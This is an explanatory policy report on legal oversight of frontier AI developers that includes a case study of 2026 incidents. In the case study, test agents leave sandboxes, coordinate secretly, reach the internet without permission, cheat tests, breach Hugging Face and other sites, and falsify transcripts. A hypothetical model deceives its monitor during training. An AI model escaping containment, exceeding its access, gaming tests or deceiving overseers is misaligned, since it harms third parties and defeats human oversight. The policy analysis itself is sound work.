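# Government powers over frontier AI developers, compared with lawsuits and market pressure

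## Three ways to hold an AI developer to account

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability of the time. There are only a handful, and *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as examples. Three kinds of pressure can make such a company answer for the dangers of its work. Governments may hold formal powers over it, meaning legal authority to demand information, inspect the company, restrict or direct its work, or take it over, with a penalty for refusal. Courts can order it to pay for harm it has caused, a duty called liability. Investors, lenders, insurers, customers and staff can make carelessness expensive by charging more or by taking their money and labour elsewhere, which economists call market discipline.

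Researchers disagree about whether to rely most on government powers, lawsuits or market pressure. The answer depends partly on when in a model's life cycle the danger arises.

### From training to release

A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To make one, a developer starts a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the numbers inside the function (its weights) for weeks or months until it predicts text well. The training data includes much of what is on the internet. The developer then trains the model further, and may reward it for succeeding at tasks (reinforcement learning) or add data from a specialised field. The trained model can answer questions or work as an agent, planning and carrying out a long series of steps on a computer.

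Before any customer sees a model, its developer can use it internally, for instance to work on the company's own software. The developer may release the model later. It can sell access while keeping the weights on its own machines, admit a few selected users first, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

Product liability law is built around things that companies sell, but an AI model can cause harm before it is sold. Ramakrishnan points out that a model used internally could escape its testing environment and do damage outside, and that thieves could copy weights the developer failed to secure. And when something goes wrong in a training run, the company's own employees may be the only people who know about it.

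### A ladder of formal powers

Formal powers over a company range from a right to receive reports to outright control. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveys the powers that the US government already had in July 2024. Of the five examples below, all but the nuclear one come from that survey.

| Rung | What the authority can do | American example |
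|---|---|---|
| Be informed | Demand reports and records | Defense Production Act, Title VII: the President may collect information from industry |
| Inspect and test | Look for itself, without relying on the company's account | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
| Block or restrict | Stop a release, sale or export, or attach conditions | Export Administration Regulations: some exports, including software and data, need a licence |
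| Direct | Order the company to do something | Defense Production Act, Title I: the government can put certain contracts ahead of others |
| Take over | Seize or shut down what the company runs | Communications Act, section 606(c): seizure or shutdown of electronic devices in a national emergency |

The stronger powers depend on the weaker ones, because officials cannot order anyone to fix a fault they don't know about. The government may also never use some of the powers it has. Bullock and colleagues found that it was already applying its information and export powers to AI. They thought it "reasonably likely" that it would use the contract power and unlikely that it would use the shutdown power. They concluded that the existing powers, even combined, could not amount to a proper system for tracking and licensing frontier models, and that Congress would have to legislate.

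Even a basic reporting requirement can be fragile. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models report on their training, their security and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department was demanding reports by late January 2024, but Bullock and colleagues noted that July that it had published no rule setting out what companies had to report. Opponents objected that Congress wrote the act to boost production, not to restrict it, an argument Bullock and colleagues thought legally weak. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had decided the question.

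Governments can use any of these powers in one of two styles. In ordinary safety regulation, an agency publishes a standard, companies comment on it, and a company that objects to a decision can go to court. National-security-style oversight is much more closed. The standard itself may be secret. Executive Order 14409, for example, covers models above a classified threshold of cyber capability. The President and a few officials have wide discretion to decide case by case, and courts have little room to review their decisions. Officials worry mainly about what a foreign adversary might do with the technology, and less about the company's own mistakes.

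The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, is an older example of this approach. By statute, courts may not review a President's decision to block a deal, although a federal appeals court held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that the government had to show the buyer the unclassified evidence. Secrecy has a justification for frontier AI, because an adversary could use a published threshold to identify which models are worth stealing. But it also forces companies to guess the rule and prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply it fairly.

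### Before the harm and after it

A speed limit binds a driver who has hit nobody, while a suit for damages needs a victim. Lawyers call the first kind of control *ex ante* (before the event) and the second *ex post* (after it). The line is less sharp than it looks, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them now. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rests much of his case on this: the expectation of liability shapes what companies do, whether or not a court ever awards anything. (Tort law is the body of law under which injured people sue for compensation.)

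Whether market pressure makes a product safer depends partly on who gets hurt. Steven Shavell (2008), in the dictionary entry *liability for accidents*, notes that customers who fully understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, so the seller has an incentive to make it safe even without liability. This doesn't protect strangers. A pedestrian, for example, has no contract with the driver and cannot offer a lower price for careless driving. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality, and Weil considers it the central problem of frontier AI. If a model helps terrorists build a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer.

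So customers are a weak check on the worst risks. Investors and insurers are a stronger check only to the extent that the company may have to pay for the harm, which is largely up to courts and governments. To that extent, market pressure to prevent harm to outsiders depends on lawsuits and government powers.

### Shavell's four tests

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) is the usual starting point for choosing between courts and regulators. He says the choice depends on four things: whether regulators or private parties know more about the risk, whether the party that does the harm could pay for it in full, whether that party might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

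A companion paper, Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, models the first three algebraically. Suppose a company spends x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)h. A company that always pays for all the harm it does bears exactly that total, so it chooses the best x without instructions. But if victims sue only with probability q, the company minimises x + p(x)qh and spends too little. Having assets worth less than h weakens its incentive to take care in the same way.

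As an invented example, suppose p(x) = 1/(1 + x), with x in millions of dollars, and h is $100 million. The best spending on care is then $9 million, which leaves a 10% chance of an accident. If only one in four harms leads to a suit, the company spends $4 million, and the chance of an accident doubles to 20%. Courts could correct this by quadrupling damages in the suits that are brought, which is Shavell's remedy for injurers who sometimes escape liability.

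A regulator can require companies to spend on safety whatever the odds of a lawsuit. But in the model, the regulator does not know how much harm each company could do. If half the companies could do harm of 4 and half could do harm of 196, the right spending is 1 for the safer companies and 13 for the more dangerous ones. A regulator who knows only the average harm, 100, sets a single standard of 9, which makes the safer companies spend too much and lets the more dangerous ones spend too little.

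In Shavell's model, regulation therefore works better than liability when suits are rare enough, when companies' assets are small enough relative to the possible harm, or when the companies are much alike. Otherwise liability works better. Using both is generally better than using either alone, because fear of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies take more care than the law requires, which allows the legal minimum to be lower. But if the threat of having to pay damages is weak enough, adding liability to regulation achieves nothing, and this exception matters for AI. In the 1984 article, Shavell thought society had on the whole divided the work sensibly, with courts handling ordinary accidents and regulators handling major hazards to health and the environment.

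### The tests applied to a frontier developer

Liability has its clearest advantage in the use of knowledge. Weil argues that government agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that train them, so the agencies' rules will be too strict in some places and too lax in others. A company that must pay for harm can use its better knowledge, including to look for safety measures that no regulator has thought of.

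Ramakrishnan accepts that the companies have the expertise but draws nearly the opposite lesson. Because everyone else relies on developers to identify the risks, he finds it disturbing that liability gives them a reason not to investigate. A company that studies a hazard and records its findings may be creating evidence for a future plaintiff. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) instead draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that openness reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. Both could be right, since good records help a careful company once someone has sued it, but a company that does not yet know what it would find may still prefer not to find out.

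A company can know its technology better than officials do without fully understanding the risks. Ramakrishnan notes that nobody yet understands some of the most severe risks well, such as a model escaping human control. The advantage that Shavell credits to private parties is smaller where they are partly guessing too. A duty to report would narrow the gap further by giving officials some of what the company knows.

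Developers' limited ability to pay is a reason to favor regulation, at least for the largest harms. A catastrophe could cost more than even a very rich developer is worth, leaving it judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages. Weil concedes that existing tort law deters such disasters too little, but he thinks courts or legislatures could change the rules to make up for this.

It is harder to estimate how likely a developer is to escape being sued. Weil expects victims to trace AI harms to a particular system more easily than they could trace climate damage to a particular polluter. He allows for exceptions. For example, if a developer publishes its weights, and this helps rivals catch up and pushes another company into a careless release, the first developer would almost certainly owe nothing. Lawsuits leave a larger gap before release. If a model gets out of its test environment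 and staff catch it before it injures anyone, nobody can sue, even if it came close to causing harm.

Courts have work to do only when harm occurs, while a regulator needs staff every year, so liability has lower running costs when harm is rare. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. A regulator would also have only a handful of companies to watch, and its budget looks modest beside the hundreds of billions of dollars they together spend on AI. Mistaken rules and delayed products could cost far more than inspectors' salaries, but that objection concerns the regulator's knowledge rather than its running costs.

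Together, the tests support using liability where harms are modest and visible, but give little support for relying on it against a catastrophe or a fault that stays inside the company. The two legal scholars disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law, which makes a company pay if it failed to take reasonable care, but also calls for urgent regulation before harm occurs. Weil wants to rely mainly on liability, but would have legislatures require insurance before a company deploys a dangerous model. He also accepts that some direct rules may be necessary where foreign states try to steal model weights.

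### Five questions for comparing cases

The same five questions apply to a reporting law, an export order and a shareholder's complaint, even though the three seem to have little in common.

The developer may have to disclose information to a safety regulator, a security agency, a court or investors. Some arrangements don't require it to disclose anything.

Some of a developer's duties begin only after a person has been hurt or property damaged, while others begin earlier, when staff notice a fault during training or internal use.

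A reporting deadline of hours gives an authority some chance to intervene while a training run is still going, whereas with a deadline of months it learns what happened only afterward.

Those who receive information about a developer can act on it in different ways. A government body can use whatever level of power it has been given. A judge may award damages or order the company to change its conduct, and an investor can sell their shares.

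*Who can overrule the recipient?* A court may suspend an agency's order, a President may withdraw a predecessor's order, and a controlling shareholder can outvote all the other shareholders.

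## The 2026 agent incidents and who was told

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, and had left off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment without internet access. But agents that were stuck, often on tasks that turned out to be impossible, found a way to leave messages for one another. They then got onto the internet and looked for ways to cheat the test.

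Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, sent three people into OpenAI to study how the agents had behaved. The best figures on scale come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents running a research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, did the rest, with fewer safeguards than customers' versions have.

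The trouble had started two months earlier, when agents began leaving each other messages during training runs. The case therefore involves both training and testing, and rules that apply only after a model's release would have covered almost none of it.

### Eight weeks from first sighting to public notice

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that dates the main events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
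|---|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as its report shows |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees some of the messages and the internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual activity | On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, and advise that the run need not stop |
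| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service | The security team opens an incident, but its leaders do not grasp the role of the message board |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw in that software | JFrog, the company that makes it |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems | |
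| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach | The public, but not that OpenAI's models were behind it |
| 19 July | Another security alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its models' involvement | The public |

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and told the public the next day. Most of the eight weeks had passed before OpenAI made that connection. One team saw the message board in late May and on-call staff came across it again a month later, but the leaders handling the July incident either did not know about it or did not see what it meant. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response."

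This matters for any law that sets a deadline from when a company discovers a problem. If what an ordinary research team knows counts as the company's knowledge, the deadline would run from around 26 May. If only the leadership's knowledge counts, it may not run until July, and for the attack on Hugging Face not until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI told JFrog before any other outsider because security engineers have a long-standing custom of warning software makers about flaws, and it did so within a day. It had no similar custom to follow when agents started coordinating without permission, and it has since argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such incidents, according to Fortune (2026).

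A company can't count on the agents to raise the alarm either. OpenAI found that some of them recognised the attack as wrong and declined to take part. But none alerted a human, according to a letter to the company from Representative Greg Casar, which drew on the published reports (Casar 2026). The agents also tampered with the evidence. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the activity transcripts it evaluated. Investigators could still reconstruct most of what happened, but a regulator who relied on a developer's logs would need some way to check them.

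### What reached the authorities

Hugging Face told law enforcement about the breach, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A White House official told Reuters that President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed by 23 July, two days after OpenAI made the incident public (*Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026).

It is harder to establish what OpenAI itself told the government, and when. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. But when Casar asked whether OpenAI had shared information with any agency, its reply of 31 August named none. The account of the response in OpenAI's technical report also names only companies and outside advisers, so it gives no date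 on which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI, learned of the incident. OpenAI may have briefed officials without publishing the fact, but outsiders cannot tell whether any federal body heard before the public did.

California's SB 53, which was in force, requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents, but it did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency services office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold," Mission Local reported. The law excludes conduct during the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. There was no comprehensive federal AI law either, so OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July was voluntary.

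Politicians then asked for more information. On 31 July the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, one from each party, requested a briefing in a letter released by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). On 4 August state attorneys general sent a letter, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), accusing OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation.

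Casar's exchange with OpenAI shows how little a letter can compel. He asked for the agents' logs and did not get them. OpenAI referred him to its publications and to METR's investigation, which he called insufficient because OpenAI had chosen the investigators and limited the dates they could examine. By 2 September he was still waiting to hear how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission from training or testing. He also wanted to know how many times in the past year a model in internal use had exceeded its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. No public count of any such events exists.

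Bonta may have more leverage than Casar did. OpenAI made commitments to state attorneys general when it restructured as a for-profit company. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that these commitments covered the decisions at issue, including how to supervise an untested model and how soon to restart it. If so, the attorneys general already had power over OpenAI's conduct before anyone was hurt, though that power would not extend to developers that never made such commitments.

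### Incidents that outsiders found first

The agents also used sites other than Hugging Face. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had taken over a German wiki in May and used it to swap tips on cheating in tests. According to Fortune, OpenAI called this a kind of misalignment it had already disclosed, but did not say what it had known or when. Days later, Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) drew on six independent investigations to identify more than 10 further websites that agents had used for unauthorised communication, though this did not amount to hacking.

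In May, nearly two months before the main attack, agents also took over Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI had described some of this in its August technical report and said there was no evidence connecting it to the July breach.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had visited two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and used Census Bureau data. It found this while reviewing what agents did with internet access during training and testing. The agents read public pages, and the company found no sign that they had used SEC credentials or changed anything. The same day, the research lab Transluce announced that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on a Department of Education website (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI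 says its models engaged with US government websites*). The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its systems. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at several state governments, though it could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

OpenAI said it was notifying organisations as it identified possible effects on their systems. Huamani and Burke give no dates for the visits or for any notice to the agencies, so the delay could have been days or months. The government was a victim as well as a possible regulator, and it still depended partly on a private lab searching the open web.

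Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Meta disclosed a similar breakout at about the same time. California's reporting law covered neither company's incidents, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted, so these disclosures were also voluntary. Their timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted them, or at least made it easier for competitors to come forward. It is also unclear how many earlier incidents companies kept to themselves.

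Some of the incidents came to light through outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July during its own evaluations. It stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. The next day Irregular, a private testing company, told OpenAI that a misconfigured environment had let OpenAI's models onto the internet. Scientific American reported that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the behaviour in AISI's report on unsanctioned internet activity, and that the severity of that behaviour surprised the institute. AISI didn't need a reporting law to find this out. But outside testers see only the models they receive, and the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was one that OpenAI kept for its own research.

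### The pause OpenAI imposed on itself

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did work on products for customers.

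OpenAI delayed the release of Astra, an upcoming model, for two reasons. One was the attack, although Astra had played no part in it. The other was early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety policy. OpenAI had voluntarily told the Trump administration that it would delay the release, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

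Separately, the company shut down the research model behind the attack. It reported that all work with that family of models had stopped by 23 July, but then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. A government order to stop a model would also require finding every copy.

OpenAI said the pause came at "great cost" and delayed its research. It now estimates that extra monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Under new rules, staff must halt an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. Had that rule applied on 27 June, the on-call staff would have had to justify letting the run continue. The response plan also provides for notifying affected parties "where appropriate," which leaves the decision to the company.

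OpenAI acted within weeks, at its own expense and without an order, which supporters of self-regulation can fairly cite. But it also chose which training to pause and for how long, and no authority could have required a longer pause. Its announcement gave no start or end date that an outsider could check.

### Staff as a source of warning

*The New York Times* reported on 29 September that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives well before the attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no extra security followed. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the critic Gary Marcus (2026) reproduced the article's opening and called for OpenAI to replace its management.

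The *Times* based this on messages its reporters had seen and on workers it did not name. OpenAI's August publications support the employees on one point, which is that the company had automated systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble but did not run them on the tests that led to the attack. It later estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI attributed the failure to gaps in monitoring and weak escalation, which is a milder explanation than executives hearing a warning and putting the release schedule first.

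Employees who can't get managers to act might turn to an outside evaluator. METR was the obvious candidate, but the terms of its investigation show how much it depends on the companies it studies. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July, which left out the first sightings in May, and excluded its own handling of the incident. It could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR stood by its conclusions and praised OpenAI's openness, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgment calls in drafting.

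## State laws that require incident reports: California, New York and Illinois

California already had a reporting law in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but state officials concluded that the law didn't cover the attack. The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious bill by state senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047, which would have required developers to keep the ability to shut their models down. Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations.

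*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Companies hold much of the expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. The evidence should also help legislators write better laws later. SB 53 does much more for the companies' part of this plan than for the government checks.

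### Which companies it covers

Under SB 53, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It would take 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 29 days to reach that threshold. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run intended to exceed the threshold. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

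SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report with each new model. Only large developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and only they can be fined. A well-funded start-up with enormous computing power but little revenue must therefore report incidents, but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't.

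### What counts as a critical safety incident

Four kinds of event qualify, and three of them require actual harm.

| Event | Further condition |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm results |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results |
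| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The conduct shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and did not occur in a test designed to bring it out |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

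These conditions leave out some alarming events. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt as a result. It also would not require a report if an agent escaped and did $900 million of damage to other companies' systems, unless the agent had deceived its developer.

### A model that evades its monitoring during training

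Suppose a large developer is partway through a training run. The model has learned to write misleading notes about its actions, so an automated monitor misses it copying files to a machine it has no permission to use. An engineer notices, and nobody has been harmed.

The company is a frontier developer because it intended the run to pass the threshold. It is less clear whether the model is a frontier model during the run. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so on a literal reading a model does not qualify until it passes that threshold. With the chips in the illustration above, that could exclude the first month of training. If the misbehaviour starts during reinforcement learning on a model that has already passed the threshold, the model qualifies, because the earlier computing counts.

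Because nobody was injured, only the deception clause could apply. Misleading notes are plainly deceptive, but a model that only acted while no monitor was running would probably not have deceived anyone. The exception for tests doesn't apply, because this was ordinary training. The conduct must also have shown "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the statute does not define. Copying files without permission could be an early step towards escaping the developer's control, but the company could also reasonably argue that a few copied files don't make a disaster with 50 deaths more likely. The company makes this judgment itself, at least initially, and if it decides not to report, officials may never learn of the incident.

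If the company decides the incident qualifies, it has 15 days from discovery to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The company need not attach logs, explain the cause or disclose whether the run is continuing. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must alert the appropriate police or public safety agency within 24 hours.

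If the company decides that the incident does not qualify, it has no immediate duty to tell anyone. Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose. But the statute lists a model's "development" and "use" separately when it defines catastrophic risk, so a company could classify a training fault as development and leave it out. A company must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to outsiders, so the requirement doesn't cover models that stay inside the company, like the research model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face.

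Whether the Hugging Face attack had to be reported is less clear than the state's answer suggested. LawAI, a legal research group, found it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois. SB 53's exception for tests covers only those designed to make a model deceive its developer, while OpenAI's ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. The agents also falsified some of their records, but small falsifications may not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

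### What the state can do with a report

Cal OES must review each report a developer files. It or the attorney general may then pass the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand training logs, send inspectors, stop a training run or delay a release, which leaves it with the weakest level of formal power. The attorney general can investigate suspected lawbreaking under other state laws. But a company that honestly reports an alarming fault has not violated SB 53, and it can keep training unless its own framework forbids it.

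Fifteen days is also a long time in a training run. If the agents' message board had counted as a critical safety incident, and OpenAI had discovered it on 27 June, when on-call staff traced it, the report would have been due on 12 July, while the attack on Hugging Face was under way.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A large developer can be penalized for failing to report an incident or to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, or breaking its own framework. Even for a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A fine that small is unlikely to determine whether a company delays a flagship model, although the publicity around a lawsuit might matter more.

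The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Developers and members of the public can submit them confidentially through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The Legislature reasoned that details of an incident could endanger the public or compromise the response. Secrecy may also make companies more willing to report, since a public report could help someone sue them. But it keeps other developers from learning about faults their own models might share. Outsiders cannot yet tell how many reports Cal OES has received, because it does not have to produce anonymised annual summaries until January 2027.

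SB 53 also does not provide for an independent investigation after an incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* identifies this as a general weakness of current reporting rules.

### Holding a company to its own framework

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety standards they write for themselves, but it sets none of its own. A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard this requirement can be to enforce. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk threshold and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards.

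OpenAI disputed this reading of its framework, called the wording ambiguous and said it believed it was complying with the law. Fortune reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The dispute suggests that companies have a perverse incentive to write vague safety promises, which are harder for the attorney general to enforce. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Still, a broken safety promise that once mainly damaged a company's reputation can now lead to a state lawsuit.

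### Protection for staff who report a danger

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a danger or use contracts to silence them. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to fix the problem. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

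If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

These protections are substantial but cover only a small group. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. An engineer outside the safety teams who discovers a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking and so is little help when a danger involves no violation. SB 53 also does not protect reports to journalists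 or outside evaluators such as METR.

The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring would have been protected from retaliation if handling risk was part of their job and they had grounds to believe the danger was catastrophic. The law would not have required the executives to follow their advice.

### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

After the summer's incidents, Newsom began reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including the "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

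The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, put no new duties on developers, since a governor cannot rewrite a statute by order. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The agency had to consider four in particular:

- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' labs for periodic audits
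- having such organisations verify the companies' safety frameworks and reports
- requiring a mechanism to shut down frontier models, with continuing checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control of the kind seen that summer

The order also set 2027 deadlines for carrying out two laws Newsom had just signed. SB 813 creates a system for certifying the verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

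The recommendations came out on 18 November and went further than the order had required. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

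Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the shutdown power as a backstop for when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The reporting deadline would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. OpenAI's report would have been due on 29 June, twelve days before the attack began, if the shorter deadline and a wider definition had applied in June and the on-call staff's knowledge had counted as the company's.

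Independent auditors are easier to influence if the companies they audit choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs would keep working with them. The November report suggests that officials could assign auditors to companies instead, and that the state should license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lose their independence or lack expertise.

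The power to order a shutdown would be much stronger than any power in SB 53, and easier to misuse. Officials who misread an incident could halt a service that many businesses depend on. Cal OES would need technical staff who could judge a company's account of an incident within hours.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December 2026, and Newsom will leave any decision on them to his successor, Xavier Becerra. Becerra has promised to act quickly to require fuller incident reports and give the state "real shutdown authority". Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation.

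### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. According to her office, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The act also creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

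The shorter deadline clearly improves officials' chances of acting during a training run. But a company that takes three weeks to determine what happened could still report late without breaking the rule, depending on how strictly New York polices the delay. Putting the new office inside a financial regulator may matter as much as the deadline, because that department has long supervised companies that would prefer to keep their problems private.

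Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which also makes frontier developers report critical safety incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats the three states' laws as a group built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws' similarity limits the burden on companies, but it could also spread California's narrow definition of an incident to other states.

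### The federal challenge to state laws

On 11 December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365 to discourage states from regulating AI. He directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, for instance as unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026.

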